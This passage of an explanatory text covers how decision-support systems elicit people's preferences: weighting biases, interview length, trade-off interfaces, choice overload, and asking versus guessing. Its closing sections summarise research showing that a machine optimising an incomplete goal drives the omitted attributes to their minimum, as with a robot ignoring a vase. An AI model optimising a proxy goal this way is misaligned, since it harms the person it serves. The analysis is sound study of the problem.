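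A second distortion is range bias, the tendency to adjust points too little when an attribute's range changes. Suppose fares on a route run from 200 to 600 dollars, and a traveller values each dollar saved as much as any other dollar, and each hour saved as much as any other hour. In swing weighting, she gives 100 points to cutting the fare from 600 dollars to 200, 60 to cutting the flight from ten hours to six, and 40 to removing the connections. Then the most expensive flights sell out, leaving fares between 200 and 400 dollars. Going from the highest fare to the lowest is now worth half as much to her, so it should get 50 points. The table shows what happens if she makes the full adjustment, half of it, or none.

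| | Original range | Full adjustment | Half the adjustment | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for fare | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Points for duration | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Points for connections | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Weight of fare | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Implied value of an hour saved | \$60 | \$60 | \$40 | \$30 |

People often adjusted too little in the experiments that Riabacke and colleagues reviewed, so a typical answer probably lies to the right of the "full adjustment" column. The differences in the last row can change which flight the machine books. Suppose one flight is two hours shorter than another, costs 100 dollars more and has the same number of connections. The traveller should take it, because the time is worth 120 dollars to her. With only half the adjustment, the machine values the time at 80 dollars and books the slower flight.

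More questions of the same kind won't correct either distortion, since consistent errors only make a Bayesian program more confident in the wrong weights.

### Whether long interviews spoil the answers

Long interviews are thought to tire people and make them start satisficing, which means taking shortcuts to save effort. They might skip instructions, rush, or pick an answer because of its position on the screen. Much of the recent evidence comes from conjoint experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between or rate options whose attributes vary at random.

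In surveys from early 2015, 4,921 Mechanical Turk workers each faced 30 choices between two invented candidates for US president. The number of attributes per candidate, drawn at random, ranged from 4 to 20, and education and party were always among them. If the workers became careless, these two attributes should have predicted their choices less and less well.

| | First choice | Second choice | Thirtieth choice |
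|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education on the chance of being chosen | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Effect of party | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Variation in choices explained by the two | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, which is too early for fatigue to be a likely cause. After that, the numbers hardly changed. Other attributes, such as the candidates' ages and policies, showed a similar pattern, and so did the answers of 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel.

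Testing the effect of the number of attributes is harder, because an extra attribute also adds information. If a table leaves out a candidate's views on same-sex marriage, for example, voters may use party as a clue to them. Adding those views would then reduce the effect of party even if everyone was still paying full attention. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, call this masking. To avoid it, they looked for filler attributes that people could not guess from the four attributes of interest, such as the name of a candidate's elementary school. They then asked people to choose between Senate candidates or hotel rooms described with different numbers of these fillers.

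Quality fell only modestly as the lists grew. Even with 35 fillers, people consistently used the attributes that mattered, such as a candidate's policies or the view from the hotel room. The decline was slightly larger among commercial panel members than among Mechanical Turk workers.

This is hard to reconcile with the old rule of thumb in market research that people can handle only five or six attributes at a time. Psychology gives the rule some support, as Bansak and colleagues cite an upper limit of around nine pieces of information in working memory. But people don't need to remember a table that stays on the screen, and they can skip the rows that don't interest them. A short list also has a drawback, because masking affects elicitation too. For example, a booking site that never asks about delays can record a wish for punctuality as loyalty to an airline.

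Still, the experiments don't show that anyone can weigh 35 attributes against each other. The researchers chose fillers that told people nothing about the attributes of interest, and a filler such as the name of an elementary school is easy to ignore. Someone with 15 real concerns about a home has a harder task. People also often decide by one or two important attributes as a shortcut, and someone who chose every candidate by party alone would make the effect of party look perfectly stable.

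The results are also averages over thousands of people, whereas a machine acting for one traveller needs that traveller's own weights. The Mechanical Turk workers were experienced at surveys, were paid 1.25 dollars, and almost never dropped out, but a shopper can close the page at any time. So the evidence suggests that 30 familiar choices need not make people careless, but it is little guide to how many choices they will put up with without pay.

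### Learning while answering

Answers can also improve during an interview. Oliveira and Dias, in *The potential learning effect of a MCDA approach on consumer preferences*, give four reasons why later answers might differ from earlier ones: people get used to the format of the questions, find out what they want, get tired or bored, or stay attached to something they saw in the first question.

Getting used to the format and finding out what one wants should both make answers more consistent, while fatigue should make them more random. These effects can cancel out, so people may be getting tired even if their answers stay equally consistent over 30 choices. In the choice model introduced earlier, a person who slightly prefers one flight might pick it 73% of the time. If practice doubled the utility gap relative to the random error, she would pick it 88% of the time. If fatigue then halved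 that ratio, she would be back at 73%.

Researchers try to separate these effects by repeating the first question at the end or by giving each person the questions in a different order. Oliveira and Dias list 12 studies of learning in surveys, on subjects from frozen orange juice to forest management. They count ten as finding that people learned their preferences during the survey, while the other two found that preferences barely changed. However, several of the ten show only that preferences changed, which could mean that people came to understand their own wishes better or that the questions pushed them towards a different answer.

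Oliveira and Dias had over 200 people answer choice questions about electric, hybrid and conventional cars, then go through a longer interview that built a multiattribute utility function, then answer more choice questions. The car rankings implied by the two sets of choices differed significantly. They think the interview may have helped people learn what they wanted from an unfamiliar product. But everyone went through the interview, so some of the change could have come from practice with the first set of choices. Oliveira and Dias also note that people in earlier studies generally found this kind of interview more demanding than choice questions.

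The value of a long interview depends partly on how familiar the decision is. Someone who flies every week has little to learn from a tenth question about delays, but someone buying a first electric car may not know how much driving range matters to her until she has made several choices.

### Checking answers against each other

Decision analysts reply that an interview should not rely on any single answer. The interviewer can repeat questions, ask about the same trade-off in two ways, and show people what their answers imply. Riabacke and colleagues describe good practice as a cycle in which people revise the model as their views develop.

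In *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal, who repeatedly picked one car out of three. Their answers were often inconsistent. Someone answering such questions can prefer car A to car B, B to C, and C to A, which no utility function can reproduce.

A program searched for the additive utility function that contradicted people's answers the least, and the function it found fit them with a fairly small error. Many functions usually fit equally well, and some put nearly all the weight on one attribute. When the program picked the least extreme one, it agreed better with what the same people said in a more detailed interview. This modestly supports using two methods side by side, since the detailed interview made it possible to tell which way of processing the choices worked better.

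A repeated question doesn't have to come long after the original. In *Who's to blame for survey instability*, Jenke and King varied the number of other questions between two identical conjoint questions and found that it had little or no effect on how often people changed their answers. They suggest this is because the options are too complicated to remember.

When two methods give different weights, the machine can first check whether the difference changes the decision. Suppose our traveller's choices give delay a weight of 0.6 and her matching answers give it 0.5. Flight B wins either way, so the machine can book it without asking her anything more. If matching gives delay only 0.35 and class keeps its weight of 0.1, flight A wins by about 0.07. The machine should then show her both flights and explain that her two sets of answers favour different ones.

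The program can also translate weights into trade-offs that are easier to judge. The traveller whose range of fares was halved may not notice anything wrong with a weight of 0.50. She is more likely to object if the program shows her the message, "Yesterday your answers implied that an hour of your time was worth 60 dollars, and today they imply 30. Which is closer?"

The best evidence that feedback changes answers comes from research on bets. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated preference reversals by using markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Few people booking a flight would put up with that. These results also show only that people can learn to be consistent. A traveller could make two answers consistent by using the same wrong value for her time in both, and a consistency check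 would not detect the error.

### What the interview is for

If a question helps to create a preference, it is less clear what an accurate answer would be. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare elicitation to architecture rather than archaeology, because the interviewer helps to build a set of values instead of uncovering an existing one. They propose a "building code" that lists the faults that can occur when people construct preferences and ways to guard against them. One such fault is that people tend to avoid trade-offs between attributes. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, report that the suggested remedies include swing weighting, which makes people consider the range of each attribute, and telling people which weights their judgements imply.

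How a program should learn people's preferences depends on its purpose. A shop that wants to predict what customers will buy should question them under conditions like those in the shop, including the ones that distort their choices. If customers will choose from a shelf, a choice question is better than matching because it has the same bias towards the most important attribute. A program meant to help a customer decide well should try to remove such distortions, so it can learn only a limited amount from watching her choose. If she always eliminates late flights first and then takes the cheapest one left, Carenini and Poole would regard that as a strategy for saving effort, which may not match the trade-offs she would make after thinking them through.

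Carenini and Poole also raise an objection to the efficient questioning described in the previous section. If a program asks for only three answers and fills in the rest from other people's preferences, the user has thought about only three trade-offs. Although the program may well arrive at the right weights, she may not understand a recommendation that depends on the other trade-offs, or may reject it. They expect this problem to be most serious in unfamiliar and complex decisions, such as those in medicine and finance.

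This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies weakly to choosing a flight when one answer about delay decides the choice. For a decision about surgery, it means that a question can be worth asking even if no answer would change the recommendation. A program that only calculates the expected value of information would never ask such a question. Carenini and Poole suggest that a detailed explanation of the advice might make up for some of the skipped questions. They leave open how a program could measure what each question contributes to a person's thinking.

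## Interfaces for showing options and adjusting trade-offs

A booking site can show our traveller some flights and let her adjust the selection, instead of interviewing her first. She learns what is on sale while she works out what she wants, and she doesn't have to answer questions about flights that don't exist. The site still has to decide which flights to show and what controls to give her.

### Why the list stays long

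As with the diving holidays, the site can start by hiding every dominated flight, meaning one that another flight matches or beats on every attribute. This leaves the Pareto-optimal flights.

With two attributes, few flights remain. Suppose the site has 100 flights with no ties, and speed has nothing to do with punctuality. If the site sorts them from fastest to slowest, a flight is Pareto-optimal only when it is more punctual than every faster one. The fastest flight always qualifies, the next has a chance of 1/2, the one after that 1/3, and so on. The average number left is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5. But each added attribute gives a flight one more chance to beat its rivals at something, so the list grows:

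| Unrelated attributes | Average number of Pareto-optimal flights out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 7 | 73 |
| 10 | 94 |

As the number of attributes grows, an interface that hides dominated options eventually has almost nothing left to hide. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, place this point where the number of attributes is about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is 13 attributes for 100 flights and 40 for a million. At that point, only about one option is dominated on average, and each further attribute halves this number.

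*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions. Under 5% were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. The paper also reports that the list is shorter when attributes improve together and longer when they conflict. For example, nonstop flights are usually quick, so counting connections as well as duration adds few flights to the list. Including price usually adds many, because better flights tend to cost more.

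*User Interface Design for Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Winder and Hiekata, 2021) warns that such a long list can lead to decision paralysis. The traveller therefore needs a way to express her trade-offs, even if nobody interviews her.

### Weight sliders

The most common control is a slider for each attribute's weight. Suppose the four sliders start at 25% each. Flight A, the fast one that lands two hours late, tops the list with a utility of 0.60, ahead of the punctual flight B at 0.50. As the traveller drags the delay slider up, the other three shrink equally to keep the total at 100%. At about 36%, flight B moves to the top. She only has to notice that the flight now at the top suits her better, without knowing that her weight for delay is 0.5.

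Sliders let a traveller state a general policy, which a booking site can apply again to next month's flights. But a slider labelled "punctuality" has the same fault as an importance rating, because it leaves out the range of possible delays. And if the sliders move independently, she can set them all to the maximum without specifying any trade-offs.

*Understanding the Role of User Interface for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Hong, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of setting weights. People could rate each attribute separately, divide 100% among the attributes, or say for each pair which attribute mattered more and by how much. In the pairwise version, a program finds the weights whose ratios best fit the answers. The task was to choose a restaurant near Seattle for an anniversary or a business meeting, using five attributes. This took five controls in each of the first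 two versions and ten in the pairwise one.

The researchers interviewed eight people who had tried all three versions. All eight said separate ratings took the least effort, but six considered them the least reliable. Six liked the precise control that percentages gave them. Seven complained about the number of pairwise controls, although six said comparing pairs made them think about relations between attributes that they had never considered. One interviewee said someone buying a house might welcome that. These are eight people's opinions, and the study didn't measure whether any version led people to a better restaurant.

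In a separate online experiment, 83 participants each used one of the three versions in two layouts, an ordinary list of controls and a chart. With separate ratings and with percentages, people found the chart more transparent than the list, by about 0.8 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The chart did not significantly change how much control they felt they had.

Controls can also let people ask for contradictory things. *CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021) describes a tool that points out such conflicts to people designing programs that sort data into categories. A user might mark some items as critical to classify correctly and also dismiss a few of them as errors in the data. The tool can detect some conflicts at once and others only after it has built a program. A booking site could likewise reject "leave after noon and land by eleven the same morning" immediately, but it would have to search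 before reporting that no nonstop flight costs less than 300 dollars.

### Moving along the Pareto-optimal set

Sliders also can't always put a balanced option first, because they rely on weighted sums. Suppose only three flights are left. The fast one scores 1 for speed and 0 for punctuality, the punctual one scores 0 and 1, and the balanced one scores 0.45 on both. Neither of the others beats the balanced flight on both attributes, but it never ranks first. If the weights add up to 1, its total is always 0.45, while one of the other two always totals at least 0.5. A traveller who can't accept a very slow flight or a very late one would want the balanced flight, but she can get it only if the interface lets her select it directly.

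In Pareto navigation, a person moves among the Pareto-optimal options and sees what each move makes worse. Doctors use it to plan radiotherapy, where a high dose to the tumour conflicts with low doses to the organs around it. In the older procedure, a planner sets targets and weights, waits for the computer to calculate a plan, and starts again if the plan is unsatisfactory. With navigation, the computer calculates a range of Pareto-optimal plans beforehand. The doctor then drags a slider to reduce the dose to one organ and immediately sees how the doses to the tumour and the other organs change. She can also set a dose limit for one organ and explore the plans that meet it.

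Craft, Hong and colleagues (2012) planned treatments both ways for ten patients with brain or pancreatic cancer. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes to 12, although the doctor's share rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6. When the doctors compared the plans three weeks later without knowing which was which, they preferred the one from navigation every time. The test was small, with ten patients at one hospital that had helped develop the method, but the difference in time is very large. The users were also experts who knew what each dose would do to a patient.

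Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, tried the idea on untrained people directing a robot through a town. The program first calculated a set of Pareto-optimal paths that differed in how quick, how safe and how well hidden from enemies they were. The participants then used four interfaces:

- **Palette:** they dragged coloured dots for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" into a mixing area, like a painter blending colours. Two drags of "quickly" and one of "safely" made a mixture of 67% and 33%.
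- **Sliders:** they set three linked percentages.
- **Prism:** they pointed to a place inside a coloured triangle, with one goal at each corner.
- **Waypoints:** they drew their own path by placing points on the map.

In the first three, the program highlighted the path whose scores came closest to the chosen proportions. So "50% quickly, 50% safely" meant a path that does about equally well on both, which isn't the same as giving both a weight of 0.5. In the three-flight example, this rule would select the balanced flight, and a traveller who weighed speed and punctuality equally and didn't mind extremes would lose 0.05. Two sets of sliders can look identical but give different results, so the designer should explain which rule the sliders follow.

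All but one of the 24 participants were university students. They watched a 19-minute tutorial and then followed written commands, such as one for a quick and safe path. Accuracy was at least 90% with the palette, the sliders and the prism, with no significant difference between them. This slightly overstates how well the interfaces worked, because the accuracy measure compares only the direction of two mixtures. If the command was to be equally quick and safe, someone who never changed the starting mixture, which weights all three goals equally, would score 82%.

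Participants also rated their workload on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. The prism was worse than the sliders on all six, while the palette and the sliders did not differ significantly on any. People still preferred the palette to the sliders, ranking it as easier and less time-consuming. Waypoints, which allowed the widest range of paths, did worst. Users had to find a good path themselves as well as decide what they wanted, and they were slower and less accurate.

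The experiment did not test the difficult part of elicitation, because the commands specified what participants should want. It also used only three goals. A triangle cannot fit a fourth, and Shaikh and Goodrich suspect that the palette would also become less intuitive with more colours to mix.

### Reacting to a proposal

In example critiquing, the site proposes a flight and the traveller says what is wrong with it, as in "like this, but cheaper." The site adds the complaint to its model of her preferences and proposes another flight. She can start without setting any weights and can mention attributes the site has no slider for, such as a connecting airport she dislikes.

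"Cheaper" alone doesn't show what she would give up for a lower price. Suppose the proposal is a punctual nonstop flight for 500 dollars. The site can offer two cheaper ones: a punctual flight with one connection for 420 dollars, and a nonstop flight for 400 dollars that lands an hour late. If she picks the one with the connection, her one choice shows both that avoiding a connection is worth less than 80 dollars to her and that avoiding the delay is worth at least 20 dollars more than avoiding the connection.

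The method can get stuck if every proposal resembles the last one, so Viappiani and colleagues add suggestions to the list. These are options that aren't the best according to the current model but would be if the user had one more preference that she hasn't mentioned. For our traveller, a suggestion might be a flight from a smaller airport. If she likes it, she has discovered a new preference. The researchers report that suggestions raised people's chance of finding their favourite option by up to 78%.

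Critiquing works partly because the user says what should change. Rating a proposal is easier but conveys less, and it worked badly in one set of experiments. In *The Intelligence in the Loop*, Ou (2023) had people rate simplified versions of 3D models. Simpler versions display faster but look worse. After each rating, an optimizer proposed a new version. Two professional artists used the system for three months, and 20 other people tried it in a lab for 90 minutes each.

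The ratings fluctuated or fell from one proposal to the next, though they should have risen if the program had been learning what people wanted. Some people said they had changed their minds, some could no longer see any difference, and some had seen a better version earlier. The program assumed that preferences stay the same, so it could not handle a change of mind. Ou suggests showing a timeline of earlier proposals, and Winder and Hiekata also want users to be able to save options and return to them. A traveller who could save a flight, for example, would not have to settle for one worse than she had already seen.

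Carenini and Poole raise a deeper objection to any method that begins with options. They recommend that someone who receives an attractive job offer first work out what she values in a job and then look for jobs that provide it, rather than start by comparing the offer with her present job. Otherwise, the options in front of her would limit what she thinks of wanting. Likewise, a traveller who spends ten minutes critiquing flights may never consider the night train. But this advice suits a change of career better than a routine booking, and Viappiani and colleagues partly answer the objection by suggesting options that the traveller hasn't asked for.

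### Whether people accept what they ask for

People can set sliders carefully and still reject the recommendations that result. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) studied this in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, where 121 participants could adjust three goals for film recommendations. The goals were relevance (how well the films fit their tastes), diversity within the list, and novelty (how little known the films were). In each of six rounds, each participant saw two lists of ten films, one based on relevance alone and one based on their stated goals. They ticked the films they would consider watching that night, rated both lists from one to five stars, and could then change their goals.

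Each participant used one of four interfaces. The ordinary sliders set linked percentages. The adjusted sliders looked the same, but the program secretly increased the weight of relevance. The relative buttons offered five choices for each goal, from "less", which halved its previous weight, to "more", which doubled it. The last interface gave people virtual coins to distribute among the goals, with four new coins each round.

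| Interface | Average weight on relevance | Share of films ticked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sliders | 0.51 | 32% | 2.74 |
| Adjusted sliders | 0.62 | 31% | 2.95 |
| Relative buttons | 0.53 | 31% | 2.85 |
| Coins | 0.42 | 25% | 2.57 |

The figures are for the lists that followed people's stated goals. Across all interfaces, people liked these lists less than the ones based on relevance alone. The relevance-only lists got 3,096 ticks and an average rating of 3.36, compared with 2,200 ticks and 2.78 for the lists that followed stated goals. The films people ticked on the latter were also more relevant, less diverse and better known than those lists as a whole. Similarly, the researchers' earlier 2023 study found that people chose less novel and less diverse films than they said they wanted.

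The stated goals may still have been accurate, because the question was about tonight. Someone may sincerely want more variety over a year but choose something familiar this evening. Even so, a designer can't assume that a slider setting predicts which options a person will accept.

Correcting the setting for people did not clearly help either. The adjusted sliders produced slightly higher ratings than the ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant, and people felt that the recommendations from the ordinary sliders fitted their interests better. Coins did worst because people who used them gave relevance the least weight, which the researchers could not explain. People still found it easier to set the goals with coins than with either kind of slider. The researchers tentatively recommend the relative buttons, which people found clearer than sliders and which led to similar choices.

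### Whether long lists put people off

Designers often keep menus short for fear of choice overload, the idea that people choose worse, or not at all, when they have too many options. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, published in 2000, in which a tasting table in a Californian supermarket held either 24 jams or 6. The large display drew 60% of passing customers and the small one 40%, but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Of everyone who passed, about 2% bought a jam when the display was large and 12% when it was small.

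Later experiments often failed to find the effect. When Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 of them, the average effect of a larger set was almost zero. But the results varied widely, and real effects in opposite directions can average to zero. Chernev and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for conditions that could explain the variation. They found more overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, for example because of time pressure, and when people were unsure what they wanted. It also mattered whether people intended to choose something or only to browse.

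*Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) uses this analysis to simulate shoppers, calculating the predicted effect as a baseline plus a term for each condition. Under this model, the same 24 options could overwhelm one person but not another.

Options can be hard to compare because none is clearly the best. This is always true of a list from which the site has removed every dominated flight, unless only one flight is left. Removing bad options therefore shortens the list but makes choosing among the rest harder.

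*A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) argues that the usual experiments underestimate overload because they count it only when a larger set leads to fewer purchases. Suppose 30 out of 100 customers like one of the six jams in the small set, and another 30 like only jams found in the large set. Without overload, 60 people should buy from the large set. If only 30 do, the usual comparison shows no effect, although half the people who could have found a jam they liked bought nothing. This argument is hard to apply because the researcher has to know, or assume, how many people would have liked the additional jams.

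In a later online shopping experiment, cited in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), Moser and colleagues (2017) asked 611 people to choose a chocolate bar from a page showing between 12 and 72 bars. The number of bars had little or no effect on how satisfied people were with their choice. Chocolate is familiar and a bad choice matters little, so this result fits the view that overload depends on the conditions.

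The evidence doesn't support a fixed maximum number of options, such as six. It supports a short list more strongly for someone choosing her first health insurance plan than for someone who books the same route every month.

Even without overload, a longer list takes longer to read, and each added option helps less. If the utilities of the available flights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the site shows k of them at random, the best one shown has an average utility of k / (k + 1). Going from 6 flights to 24 raises this from 0.86 to 0.96, and going from 24 to 100 adds only 0.03. If reading about each flight lowers the traveller's utility by 0.01, the ninth flight is the last one worth adding. If she reads quickly and loses only 0.002 per flight, the site should show 21. A site that already knows something about her preferences can choose the flights better and show fewer of them.

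The flights on a short list should also offer different trade-offs. Five nonstop flights that all land two hours late give her less choice than a list of just one of them and flight B.

### Too little control

Users also complain when they can't influence the result. In the film study, satisfaction correlated more strongly with feeling that the controls were sufficient (0.62) and effective (0.57) than with feeling that the films were relevant (0.50). All these answers came from the same questionnaire, so people who enjoyed the films may have judged the controls more kindly. Hong and colleagues heard a similar complaint in interviews, where some people found separate ratings easy to use but doubted they would lead to the best restaurant.

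Having too few options may also be a more common problem than the research on overload suggests. Reutskaja, Iyengar and colleagues (2022) surveyed consumers in six countries, and in most of them people reported having too little choice more often than too much.

An experiment by Harper and colleagues (2015), described by Dokoupil and colleagues, provides better evidence that control improves results. Users of a film site could adjust how popular and how recent their recommendations were, and they rated the adjusted lists more highly than the originals. No single setting would have worked equally well for everyone, so a better default could not have achieved this. The controls were two buttons labelled only "left" and "right", and users did not find them easy to use.

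## What the machine does about what it did not ask

A short interview leaves some preferences unknown, however well the program chooses its questions. A booking site that has learned how our traveller trades speed against punctuality still has to pick a seat, a type of ticket and an airport for the connection. It can apply the same default to everybody, guess her preferences from other people's, or avoid anything she hasn't approved.

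### Defaults

A default takes no effort from the user, and it does little harm if most people agree with it or hardly care. Suppose a site gives everyone an aisle seat, and one traveller in ten would rather have a window. If the wrong seat lowers utility by 0.01, the default lowers average utility by 0.001. If answering a question lowers everyone's utility by 0.005, the site should not ask about seats. Suppose the site also sells connecting flights as two separate tickets, so a passenger who misses the connection has to buy a new ticket. If this lowers utility by 0.2 for one traveller in ten, the average loss is 0.02, and the site should ask.

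People also rely on defaults when they hire each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation. Most contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, writing it all down takes too much effort, and courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

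Law and custom fill these gaps with implied terms. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breaking things will ignore the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines will need some way to consult the norms of the people around them, but they propose this as a direction for research and don't offer a working method. They don't recommend programming in a fixed list of norms, because norms vary so much with the situation that a complete list would be as impossible to write as a complete contract.

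### Guessing from what other people want

A guess can suit the user better than a default if her answer about one thing is a clue to her taste in another. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this for chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one example, a visitor is planning a trip to a city. Some visitors mostly like museums and historical sites, and others mostly like restaurants and cafés, but this one doesn't know the city well enough to say which type she is.

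In their model, the trip has n features, and the visitor wants each one to be either 0 or 1. One type of visitor starts with 0 for every feature and the other starts with 1. Each taste then flips with probability p, so a museum lover may still want to visit one particular café. The program knows how common each type is and how often tastes flip, but it can't ask people for their type. It asks about k features and guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the visitor's utility is:

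U = n − k − B

A question carries the same penalty as a wrong guess, so it can be worthwhile only if the answer also improves the guesses about other features.

Suppose there are ten features and the two types are equally common. If the program asks nothing, it gets half the features wrong on average, so the expected utility is 5. If it asks about one feature, it should guess that the visitor's other nine tastes match her answer. Each guess is right if neither taste has flipped or both have, which has a probability of (1 − p)² + p², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). The expected utility is therefore:

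9 × (1 − 2p(1 − p))

When p is 0.1, this comes to 7.38, so the program should ask. When p is 0.4, it comes to only 4.68, so the program should guess everything. The two strategies are equally good when p is one third.

In the first case, a second question would reduce expected utility from 7.38 to 6.56. If the second answer matches the first, the program makes the same guesses as before. If the answers conflict, the program is back to even odds about the visitor's type, so it has no reason to change its guesses.

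### People with unusual tastes

Guessing works less well for people whose tastes are rare. Suppose only one visitor in ten belongs to the second type, and p is 0.05. If the program doesn't ask a question, it gives everyone the trip that suits the majority.

| | Utility for the majority type | Utility for the minority type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| One question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

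The question would raise a minority visitor's utility by 7.6 and lower a majority visitor's by only 1.4, but majority visitors outnumber minority visitors nine to one, so average utility would fall. A program that asks only when asking raises expected utility would therefore ask nobody, and the minority would nearly always get the wrong trip. When there are more features to guess, asking can raise average utility even with a minority this small, and Park and colleagues find cases of this with 30 features.

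A designer who cares about inequality can give more weight to the people who are worst off. This changes what the program guesses as well as how many questions it asks. Suppose the two types are equally common, tastes never flip, and the program asks nothing. If it guesses 1 for all ten features, half the visitors get a utility of 10 and the other half get 0. If it guesses five 1s and five 0s, everyone gets 5, so the average is the same but nobody gets a completely wrong trip.

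Putting more weight on inequality can at first make additional questions worthwhile. But if the designer cares only about the worst outcome, the best number of questions in the model falls to zero. The lowest possible utility is 0, which a visitor gets when every guess is wrong, and more guesses make this less likely. Asking about all ten features would give everyone a utility of 10 − 10 = 0. This odd result depends on a question lowering utility by as much as a wrong guess does.

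Park and colleagues then used real preferences, 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and lowered the penalty for each question to 0.3 of the penalty for a wrong guess. They counted each person's top two kinds as liked and the other eight as not liked. The program asked about k kinds, choosing informative questions first, and filled in the most likely answers for the rest. Asking four questions gave the highest total welfare. As they gave more weight to inequality, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

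The last two figures depend on how the program guesses. Everyone likes exactly two kinds by this definition, so a program that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would make two mistakes for each person and give everyone a utility of 8. Asking about all ten kinds gives everyone only 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7. The program in the test did not adjust its guesses to the weight on inequality, although according to the theory it should. The test therefore supports asking more questions for the sake of equality only if the program can't make its guesses fairer instead.

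The model also simplifies a great deal. In it, people's tastes fall into two opposite types with independent exceptions, which is rarely true of real tastes. It also gives every feature equal weight, whereas delay accounts for half the total weight for our traveller. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot may have learned about people's preferences from incomplete or biased data, and that some people find questions more burdensome than others do.

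### Attributes that the goal leaves out

When a goal leaves out an attribute, the machine can't guess what the person wants from that attribute. It acts as if the attribute's weight were zero, which can be much worse than a poor guess.

Suppose a traveller has 3,000 dollars to spend on flights, hotels and food. Her utility is ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts she spends on each, in thousands of dollars. The more she already spends on an item, the less an extra dollar spent on it is worth to her. Her best plan is to spend 1,000 dollars on each, for a utility of 0. But she mentions only flights and hotels, so the machine maximizes ln x₁ + ln x₂ and keeps moving money from food to flights and hotels.

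| Food budget | Flights and hotels, each | Machine's score | Traveller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| 500 dollars | 1,250 dollars | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 100 dollars | 1,450 dollars | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 10 dollars | 1,495 dollars | 0.80 | −3.80 |
| 1 dollar | 1,499.50 dollars | 0.81 | −6.10 |

The machine moves the last few dollars out of the food budget even though this barely raises its score. As the food budget approaches zero, the score levels off at 0.81, while the traveller's loss grows without limit.

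*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, the person always prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The machine's goal covers only some of the attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

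The result need not be serious. If the food budget could not fall below 900 dollars, the traveller would lose less than 0.01. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level lie within a limited range. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
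- At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough.

The first condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, as in the holiday budget. When both conditions hold, the machine eventually makes the person worse off than she was at the start, whatever optimization method it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a simulated website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only revenue and engagement in the goal, leaving out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The site's overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the goal includes.

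Employers face a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research on teachers' pay by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time preparing for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better. Likewise, if the reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable, a designer may get better results by rewarding a self-driving car less for speed.

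### Freezing attributes and updating the goal

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping every attribute outside the goal at its present level. If the traveller's food budget stays at 1,000 dollars, any improvement in the machine's score also makes her better off. But it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Keeping things constant can also be the wrong aim when the world changes by itself. A gardening robot that followed this rule would have to keep cutting a young tree to stop it from growing.

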